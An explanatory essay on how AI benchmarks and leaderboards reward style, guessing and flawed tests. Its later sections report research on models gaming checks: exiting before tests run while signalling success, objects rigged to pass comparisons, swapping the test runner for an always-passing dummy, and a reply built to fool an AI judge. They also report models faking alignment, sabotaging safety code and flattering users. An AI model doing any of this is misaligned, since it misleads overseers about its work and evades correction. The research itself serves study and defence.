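The site ranks models using the Bradley–Terry model, the formula to which its researchers added a term for style. A program estimates the strengths that best fit all the votes at once, which accounts for how strong each model's opponents were. Ranking by share of wins would instead favor models that had mostly met weak opponents. The published scores use a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 10-point lead just over 51%.

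The formula can rank two models that users have never compared directly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it puts A above C. But this works only if the votes are about similar questions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, simulated four models whose tasks gradually changed from one type to another. When they withdrew one of the models halfway through, the final ranking was completely different. The questions on the real site have changed too. The share in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The researchers also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the site listed only 47 as retired.

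### Testing many versions in private

Companies can enter unreleased models on LMArena under code names. LMArena says these tests help companies "experiment and learn about what to release publicly", so selection is part of their purpose. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports that the site had run more than 300 of these tests, alongside about 400 public models.

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on the leaderboard. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. A company could test many versions and publish only the best one's score. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

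*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses a simulation to estimate how much testing several versions raises a model's score, and it gives two different figures: about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gain depends on how much the versions differ, and that the researchers chose that amount arbitrarily.

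The researchers also tried it on the real site. They entered one small model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models between the two entries. They also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied that the gap between the identical models was statistical noise, which is correct because each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way. But a company that published only the higher score would still gain four places by luck. The larger gap is harder to interpret because the two versions may have differed in appeal, but their margins of error also overlap.

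The operators estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. That would raise a model's chance of winning a vote against an equally strong model from 50% to less than 52%. They also said the advantage disappears as new visitors vote.

This answers the complaint about luck well, but not the one about appeal, because new visitors probably share the earlier visitors' tastes. LMArena argues that any large gain must come from "substantial model improvements", and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the best model is the one visitors prefer, but the length of a response had a large effect on their votes.

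Companies can also train on data from the site, since they receive the questions that visitors ask their models. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data from the Arena, and compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

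LMArena objected that a language model judged the Arena-Hard answers, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The experiment also can't show whether the answers improved in style or in usefulness, since a model can give more helpful answers without knowing more. It still shows that training on one audience's questions can greatly improve a model's results with that audience, or at least with a language model judging in its place, while the trained model's general knowledge stays about the same.

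Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit private testing, perhaps to three versions per company at a time. Under the site's September 2025 policy, companies could still test several versions and get the results privately. But the site marked a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes had come in, and it kept a public list of retired models. These changes address lucky scores and unannounced retirements, but a company can still choose the version that best suits visitors' tastes.

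The site has also found flaws in its automatic scoring. One of its newer leaderboards rates agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, partly on how reliably they run commands. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site previously used simple rules to decide whether a command had failed because of the agent's mistake. These rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures, and missed some errors hidden by chained commands. In October 2026 the site replaced them with a language model that examines each command's purpose and outcome. The old rules could have favoured agents whose mistakes were hidden, which would have selected for behaviour rather than style, but there is no evidence that any agent exploited them.

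### Llama 4's two versions

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score for one of them, Maverick. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had customised to appeal to people, and anyone who downloaded Maverick got a different model. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison that Meta should have made this clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the votes and added the downloadable version to the site. According to press reports at the time, the experimental version ranked second and the downloadable one around 32nd.

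This is the clearest example of selection for style among the cases here. Two versions of one model presumably know much the same things, so a difference of about 30 places probably had a lot to do with how they answered. Meta may also have improved other things in the experimental version, and comparing the two on accuracy would help to settle this. Meta's developers customised the model to win votes, but nothing in the episode suggests that the model itself had that aim.

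The selection also affected users less than one might expect, because Meta released the other version. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, perhaps no single model could have matched all the scores Meta announced.

Arena's April 2026 policy addresses this problem by requiring a company that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the model it tests is identical to the one it will release. The company must also make that model public within two weeks of the score. If the two models turn out to differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version.

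### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second explanation, on 2 May, said that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback and memory and the addition of more recent data. One of the changes was a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding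 sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that tested the changes separately, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the clicks.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's test datasets, but none of the company's launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and their results are compared with those for the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease and released the update anyway because users seemed to like it.

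The A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It then used the same kind of clicks in the A/B test, along with side-by-side preferences and usage data, to help decide whether to release the model. If users reward flattery, both the training and the test favour it. The testers' impressions were more independent, but they were vague and hard to weigh against the numbers.

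OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction could still reward flattery, because people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more inclined to return to a sycophantic chatbot.

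This was a change in the model's behaviour as well as its style. According to OpenAI, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It is much less clear whether the model had approval as a goal. The new system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, but that doesn't settle the question. This would be expected if the model had only a habit of agreeing, but a model that aimed to please might also have followed the new instructions.

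### Which results companies announce

Companies also choose which scores to publicise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. These mentioned 231 benchmarks, of which 63% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% for only one model. The most popular benchmark, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in just under half of the announcements.

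With so many benchmarks available, a company can easily find some that favour its model. If two equally good models take 20 tests, each will score higher on about 10 by chance. Each company could then publish only the tests its model won, and every score would be accurate.

Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding benchmark. Others used it as evidence of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

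Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and just over half of those 36 dated from 2025. A developer can also influence a benchmark it didn't create. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and agreed with its creator, Epoch AI, to keep the funding secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Mathematicians and investors who saw o3's score should have known about the funding, although it doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

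Criticism seems to have little effect on a benchmark's popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test came after FutureHouse published its review.

None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias or other safety problems. Baack and colleagues note that developers usually put safety results in longer technical documents, which the study left out. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked 11 commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026 for the 56 benchmarks in its own sample. Three releases included a test of bias. All three used BBQ, and two used no other bias test from the sample. The study lists a sycophancy test for only one release,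 xAI's Grok 4.1, although other developers may have used tests outside the sample.

Choosing what to announce changes what people believe about a model without changing the model's style, behaviour or goals. It could affect later models if developers train them to get the scores they hope to announce, but Baack and colleagues didn't measure this.

### Research ideas that score badly

Benchmarks can also affect which research ideas survive. In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) compare this process to exaptation in biology, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes useful for another. For instance, bones in the middle ear of mammals were once part of the jaw. A research idea can also become useful in an unexpected way, but only if somebody keeps working on it in the meantime. When benchmark scores largely determine what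 gets published and funded, researchers may abandon such ideas too early.

Their main example is the neural network. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a rival method called the support vector machine appeared to do better on benchmarks, and most researchers switched to it. A few continued to work on neural networks, which later became the basis of modern AI. New approaches are at a particular disadvantage because they compete with methods that researchers have spent years refining.

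The history of machine translation is harder to interpret. Neural approaches existed in 1997, but statistical ones dominated until researchers had enough data and computing power to make neural translation competitive. If neural translation was worse on the computers of the time, the benchmarks measured its immediate value correctly, but it would have been a mistake to judge its future potential by those scores.

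Lotfi and colleagues accept the objection that all these ideas succeeded in the end and that nobody can point to the ones that disappeared. But they compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to be essential. They also cite evidence that AI research has stopped becoming more varied, though they acknowledge that computing costs and industry influence contribute to this. The comparison is a good argument for keeping some variety, but it can't show how much benchmarks have harmed the field.

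There is also a strong case for benchmarks. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, credits them with driving progress in machine learning. It describes their basic method as a simple trick, which is to let people do anything they like with the training data and then rank their models on separate test data. Lotfi and colleagues agree that benchmarks have worked well for measuring capability, but they are more worried about safety and alignment, where people disagree about what success would mean. Whether a photograph contains a bird is a matter of fact, but people have to decide what should count as an aligned system. If the field adopts a safety benchmark before deciding that, researchers may start working towards a high score instead of finding out whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

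They suggest that conferences rank papers in several ways, for example by novelty and by benchmark results, and accept the best from each list. Conferences could also choose at random among papers of nearly equal merit, so that the same reviewing habits don't exclude the same kinds of work every year.

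## How does the construction of a benchmark change what it rewards?

Suppose the company whose summariser invents facts builds a benchmark to detect them. If every report in the benchmark ends with a vote, it can't show whether a program invents votes where there were none. If a summary counts as correct whenever it names the right committee, an invented vote doesn't lower its score. A grader who sees the summary without the report will miss the invention, and an automatic grader may score the longer summary higher. If "the report gives no date" earns no credit, a program scores higher by guessing a date. Each of these choices can change which summariser ranks first, even though the programs stay the same.

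### When a guess costs nothing

A benchmark rewards guessing if it gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam scored this way, who should never leave a blank. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing scores higher on average than leaving a blank. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

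Their remedy is to take off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence that a system should have before it answers. If *p* is its chance of being right, then:

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

"I don't know" scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A system that is 30% sure would score 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average by answering, compared with +0.3 under ordinary marking. The judges who deducted a quarter of a point for each bluff they caught were applying this rule with *t* at 0.2, so bluffs that succeeded 20% of the time scored zero on average.

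Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues also want the benchmark to state the penalty in each question. If the penalty is hidden, a large one favours models that answer only when confident, while a small or zero penalty favours models that guess. If the question states the penalty, the same model can adjust how readily it answers.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine marked answers simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real users' requests out of ten. Its guide gives 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, but 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help solve the problem, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and other tests reward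 admitting uncertainty. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the correct answer is often that there isn't enough information to tell.

Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that pretraining produces some errors even when the training text contains none, so scoring isn't the original source of false statements. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know a birthday, but they argue that accuracy scores discourage developers from keeping methods that do this.

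Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested that last step on 4,326 factual questions. They ran four models with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. Each cell of the table gives the score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Wrong answers cost 1 point, and the question says so |
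|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced every model's errors but also its accuracy, so a developer who went by accuracy would have dropped it. With the penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score, whether or not the researchers told the models about the penalty, so the reversal came mainly from the penalty itself. Telling the models did help them adjust. Without the safeguard, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when it didn't know about the penalty and 0.18 when it did.

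The models were still badly overconfident. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, and would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. The newer models that have replaced them may judge their own knowledge better. The experiment involved no training, so it shows which version of a system a developer would keep, but not what a system would learn from years of such scoring.

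Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a system to be. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't.

### Attempts to reward honesty about uncertainty

Other researchers have since used scoring of this kind. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial products that answer questions from a collection of documents. A wrong answer loses 4 points, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. The test doesn't tell the products about the penalty, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold. *I-CALM* (2026) states the scoring in the prompt: 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. Under those rules, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when confidence is above 70%.

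*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two methods that use the penalty in training. TruthRL subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each size of penalty. All of these are specialised tests or training experiments, whereas Kalai and colleagues wanted to change the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards. They argue that another hallucination test will have little influence while most other benchmarks reward guessing.

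Scoring rules are also easy to get wrong. *VB* (2026), a test of whether models can tell what is visible in a picture, gives 0.25 points for abstaining. A correct answer scores whatever confidence the model stated, so one given with 0.85 confidence scores 0.85 points. A wrong answer scores zero at any confidence. The designers chose this rule to keep wrong answers given with low confidence from scoring well. But the rule doesn't penalize overconfidence, so a model scores best by always claiming to be certain. If it tossed a coin between the two possible answers and claimed certainty, it would average 0.5 points, twice the score for abstaining.

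Rewarding accurate confidence has a different weakness. A model can earn reward by deliberately answering wrongly and accurately reporting that it has almost no confidence in the answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found this behaviour in several models trained with such rewards. The models mostly did this by declining to answer, which the experiment counted as wrong. A reward designed to remove the incentive prevented the behaviour. Without that precaution, a developer might mistake the refusals for honest uncertainty.

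### Automatic judges

The penalty formula assumes that the grader can recognise a wrong answer. In practice, *p* is the chance that the grader will mark the answer correct, whether or not it is. If the grader accepts convincing wrong answers 80% of the time, then at t = 0.75 such an answer scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A system can therefore still raise its expected score by bluffing, even when the penalty is heavy.

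At least four of the ten benchmarks in the survey by Kalai and colleagues use language models as judges. Sometimes the judge has a reference answer and only needs to check whether the response matches it, for example by recognising that 1.5 and 3/2 are the same number. Even then, judges occasionally accept long answers that are wrong. A judge without a reference answer has to work out what a good reply would contain, and has more opportunity to rely on style.

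Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues described several of these biases in 2023. The judges they tested often favoured an answer because of its position or length, and some seemed to favour their own writing. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. Judging each pair in both orders is a simple way to deal with this position bias.

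The same study found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another, which is a good reason to use it as a cheap substitute for them. But a judge can agree with people because it makes the same mistakes, and human raters often miss errors in assertive answers. Agreement with an expert who has checked the facts would be better evidence that the judge is accurate.

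Researchers can correct for some biases after the judging. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares each system's answers with those of a baseline system. Dubois and colleagues (2024) adjusted the verdicts for length, much as Chatbot Arena's researchers adjusted votes, by estimating how often each system would win if the answers were equally long. Telling the baseline model to be brief or wordy moved its win rate between about 23% and 64% before the correction, and between about 42% and 52% after it. The corrected ranking also matched Chatbot Arena's more closely, but this isn't independent evidence of quality because Arena voters like long answers too.

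Correcting for length does not prevent other ways of influencing a judge. Also in 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that gave the same uninformative reply to every instruction. The reply imitated the layout of the judge's instructions and substituted a made-up question for the real one. The null model won 86.5% of AlpacaEval's comparisons after the correction for length.

People designed that reply to attack a particular judge, so it isn't evidence that ordinary systems produce such replies, and newer judges may resist it. A developer choosing among 25 honestly built models would almost certainly never see one. Reinforcement learning against the same judge would be riskier, because a system that happened to produce a similar reply would get a large reward, and further training would make such replies more common.

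### Tests that reject good work and tests that accept bad work

Grading by automated tests doesn't favor long answers, but people still have to write the tests. SWE-bench uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Because the original descriptions and tests were often unclear or unfair, OpenAI had software engineers screen the problems in 2024, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

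OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark still had many faults. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original programmer's solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never named, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description did not ask for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while its tests covered three.

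OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, and recommended it to other developers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation. AI agents and researchers reviewed the 731 public tasks and judged 27.4% to be broken, while engineers who reviewed them separately judged 34.1% to be broken. In a comment on the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a reader who had independently audited the whole set reported that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

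The OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Pro also found tests with the opposite fault, which check too little and pass incomplete work. The agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. Over-strict tests are easy to notice because good work fails them, but bad work that passes a weak test looks fine until somebody reads the code closely.

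The audit of SWE-bench Verified was poorly suited to finding weak tests because it covered only problems that o3 often failed. If a problem's tests were so weak that any plausible change would pass, o3 probably passed them too often for the problem to be included. An auditor looking for weak tests would have to examine solutions that passed as carefully as those that failed.

The two faults would teach different things to a system trained on similar tasks. When tests reject correct work, a plain and complete solution often gets no reward. Training instead rewards attempts that guess the original programmer's choices, add features the user didn't request, or draw on memories of the original code. These habits can be annoying, but they don't make the work look better than it is. If every attempt fails, training has no success to reinforce, and the task mostly wastes computing time.

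When tests accept bad work, an incomplete solution scores as well as a complete one and is usually easier to write, so training will tend to favour whatever passes with the least effort. The programming models that Wen and colleagues trained on two easy tests learned something like this, since people approved more of their wrong programs after the training. This fault therefore leads more directly to apparent success, although the audits found less of it.

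Models seem able to pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If between 27.4% and 34.1% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. It could have benefited from weak tests, guessed an unstated detail, or seen the answer before.

There is good evidence that models have sometimes seen the answers to benchmark problems. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro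 because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### What a score is evidence of

A rise from 23% to 80% shows that models pass many more of these tests, but it would take further evidence to show that they have become better at software engineering. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or programming ability.

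In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues apply this idea to AI, arguing that validity depends on the claim someone makes from a score. The same benchmark can therefore support one claim but not another. A high score on SWE-bench Verified is reasonable evidence that a system can produce changes that pass the tests for these 500 problems. Claiming that it can fix faults in unfamiliar software also requires evidence that the system hadn't seen the fixes and that other projects are similar enough to those in the benchmark. Claiming that it can replace a programmer requires much more evidence, because programmers also decide what to build and ask questions when a request is unclear.

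OpenAI points out that the benchmark's task descriptions were originally part of long discussions between people, who could clear up an ambiguity by replying. The benchmark keeps only the descriptions, so a system that stops to ask which behaviour the user wants fails, while one that guesses has a chance of passing. This is the same problem that Kalai and colleagues describe, but here the choice of tasks causes it as much as the marking does.

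OpenAI favours having experts write new tasks privately and having trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. Private tasks would reduce leaks, and a reviewer wouldn't fail a good solution over the name of a function. But this would also bring back the weaknesses of human judgement, so reviewers would need enough time and information to check the work properly. A benchmark could combine automated tests with human review and examine the cases where they disagree.

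### When a flaw can shape what a system learns

A benchmark's flaw can affect a system only if developers train on the benchmark or on tasks that share its faults, or use its scores to choose which models and methods to keep. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes such training and selection from the scoring rule itself, since a rule that rewards guessing is only an incentive until somebody optimises for it. Keeping the benchmark's own tasks out of training doesn't fully prevent the flaw from spreading, because developers who build their training tasks from public code in the same way will probably reproduce many of the same faults.

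The flaw must also recur across tasks. Learning that incomplete work often passes could help a model on thousands of tests, while learning that one hidden test requires a function called `get_annotation` helps only on that test.

How common a flaw must be before it rewards superficial work depends on whether the system can recognise it. Suppose thorough work passes 60% of the time, while a superficial fix passes 90% of weak tests and 10% of good ones. If the system can't tell which tests are weak, superficial fixes score better overall only when more than 62.5% of the tests are weak, far above the 4% to 9% in the SWE-bench Pro audit. But if weak tests tend to come with a recognisable kind of task, the system can use superficial fixes on those tasks and work thoroughly on the rest. It would then pass more often than a system that was always thorough, however rare the weak tests were.

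Of these flaws, rewarding guesses probably meets both conditions most easily. It affected nearly all the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, and a model can benefit from it without recognizing it, because under right-or-wrong marking a guess is never worse than a blank. Some evidence also suggests that guessing spreads beyond the tasks that reward it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* discusses a result from Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on mathematics problems made models more likely to invent software tools in other tasks when they should have declined. The mathematics training had rewarded correct numbers and never rewarded declining. A habit of always producing something would explain this result at least as well as a goal of looking successful.

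## Does gaming a test turn into a general aim of looking successful?

A model learns very little from passing one faulty test. If it learns to pass thousands, each faulty in its own way, it could end up with a separate trick for each or with something more general. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that small shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and as something it can try to satisfy directly. Experiments related to this idea have had mixed results.

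The studies also measure different things. Hacking may spread to new tests, as we would expect if a model had learned a general aim of looking successful. It may also lead to bad behaviour that has little to do with tests, such as blackmail, which is harder to explain as an attempt to look good.

### From faulty tests to sabotage

The best-known experiment comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or through made-up documents added to its training text. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of the company's real coding tasks, choosing ones where the cheats worked. One cheat ends the program before any test has run and sends the signal that normally means success. Another returns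 an object that counts as equal to whatever a test compares it with.

Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in other situations. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about how to pretend to be aligned in about half of its responses. When they had it work on the code for their safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Training hadn't rewarded any of these behaviours. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others.

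The sabotage could serve an aim of looking successful, because the code was meant to help detect reward hacking. But helping a malicious user wouldn't make a program look better. A more natural explanation is that learning to cheat made the model act more like the cheaters in its training text, who often do other bad things too.

When a model learns to cheat on tests, whether it also misbehaves in other ways may depend on whether it takes the cheating to be wrong. One experiment tested this with inoculation prompting, which meant adding a line to the training instructions that said the cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

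The reward and the cheating were the same with and without that line. If the reward had simply taught the model to aim at apparent success, one extra line shouldn't have made so much difference. However, most of the tests measured malice. A model that considered cheating acceptable could still have learned to seek success by any permitted means, and these tests wouldn't have detected it.

Anthropic's coding tasks aren't public, so other researchers have had to build their own. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a correct program would fail. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on these, with hints about two possible cheats, until nearly all of its attempts were hacks. They then put it in invented situations where it could do harm. In one, the model was a trading assistant that could gain influence by falsely accusing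 a colleague of breaking the rules. The models that had learned to hack misbehaved more than those that hadn't, and inoculation prompting removed nearly all the difference.

An earlier replication on four open models had less consistent results. The models usually learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour varied from run to run and appeared mainly in two of the six tests. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in this replication. There was less misbehaviour to prevent, which would make any benefit hard to detect.

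### Inoculating a model in advance

Inoculation prompting only helps if developers know that a task is hackable and control the training. A model trained beforehand to treat hacking as harmless might not need the prompt. To test this, Jose and Stastny used Claude models to write roughly 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses, and trained Llama on them before reinforcement learning.

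The model seemed convinced, as it described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debates, and was more approving of examples of its own hacking. But after it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than the models that had never seen the documents. On a combined measure where higher is worse, its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Some of this difference came from the documents, which had made the model slightly worse on one test before reinforcement learning, but the difference remained without that test.

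Another set of documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, and as intended, a model trained on it gave more reasons of that sort after learning to hack. Jose and Stastny think such documents can create a new association but do not easily override one that pretraining has already established. They tested only one model on one set of problems, and companies may train on far more text of this kind. Even so, a developer who asked the model about reward hacking would have got reassuring answers that were a poor guide to how training would change it.

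In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with an invented word. Before the main fine-tuning, they trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents about AI systems that behave badly in a mode named by that word and normally otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with instructions saying it was in that mode, and tested it without the word.

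The model gave dangerous advice on 21% of new questions, compared with 49% for a model without this preparation. Other kinds of misbehaviour fell from 41% to 17%. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced dangerous advice further and reduced other misbehaviour by about as much. The method was also fragile. It didn't work consistently in a smaller model from the same family and had mixed results in a larger one. When the researchers told the 120-billion-parameter model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the invented word, the rate of dangerous advice rose from 21% to 51%, about the same as with no preparation.

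These models learned to give bad advice rather than to pass tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether gaming tests teaches a model to aim at looking successful. But it suggests that a model trained on tasks its developers know to be hackable may behave well in most conversations, then return to what it learned when something in the instructions resembles its training.

### Does the hacking itself spread?

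*School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 dataset by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, contains more than a thousand short and mostly harmless tasks. Each task includes its scoring method and is paired with an example answer that exploits it. For instance, if a thank-you note is scored on how often it uses words like "grateful", the example repeats them as often as possible. The researchers fine-tuned several models to imitate these answers.

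The models went on to exploit scoring rules in new tasks. When they could choose their grader, they tended to prefer a less knowledgeable one. This preference is better evidence of a general aim than repeated hacking, because choosing a grader is different from filling a note with thanks, and a less knowledgeable grader is useful to a system that aims to make its work look good. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, although not every model did.

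But the examples covered many kinds of task, and all they had in common was an answer that exploited the scoring. A model that learns by imitation could easily pick up the general habit of exploiting scoring. Real training includes fewer such examples, mixed in with many tasks where honest work is rewarded.

In 2026 another team used a setup closer to real training. They trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, using only reinforcement learning on a wide range of hackable coding tasks, and didn't tell them that hacks existed. Both learned to hack. The gpt-oss model often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and at one point it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also tried to hack new environments much more often than they had before training.

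However, they didn't become malicious. The training caused essentially no new misbehaviour on the same six tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. Partway through training, the researchers added an instruction that hacking was terrible and evil, hoping to make the model see itself as bad. The hacking dropped briefly, then recovered, and nothing else changed.

The hacking also spread unevenly. In a new maze task, the models could have looked through the files and found that the program calculating the reward was easy to exploit. They usually didn't look, but on the few occasions when they found the program, they exploited it. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of hacks and a slight preference for using them, rather than a strong drive to find new ones.

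A system that aimed to look successful would presumably have searched harder, so the limited searching favours a bundle of habits over a general aim. But the models may have lacked the ability to search harder, or the training may have discouraged it by slightly penalising long answers. Nearly all the tasks were about software, so it isn't surprising that the hacking spread best to other software tasks. A researcher who read the results claimed that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning had failed and never been published. If that's true, the published experiments make the effect look more common than it is.

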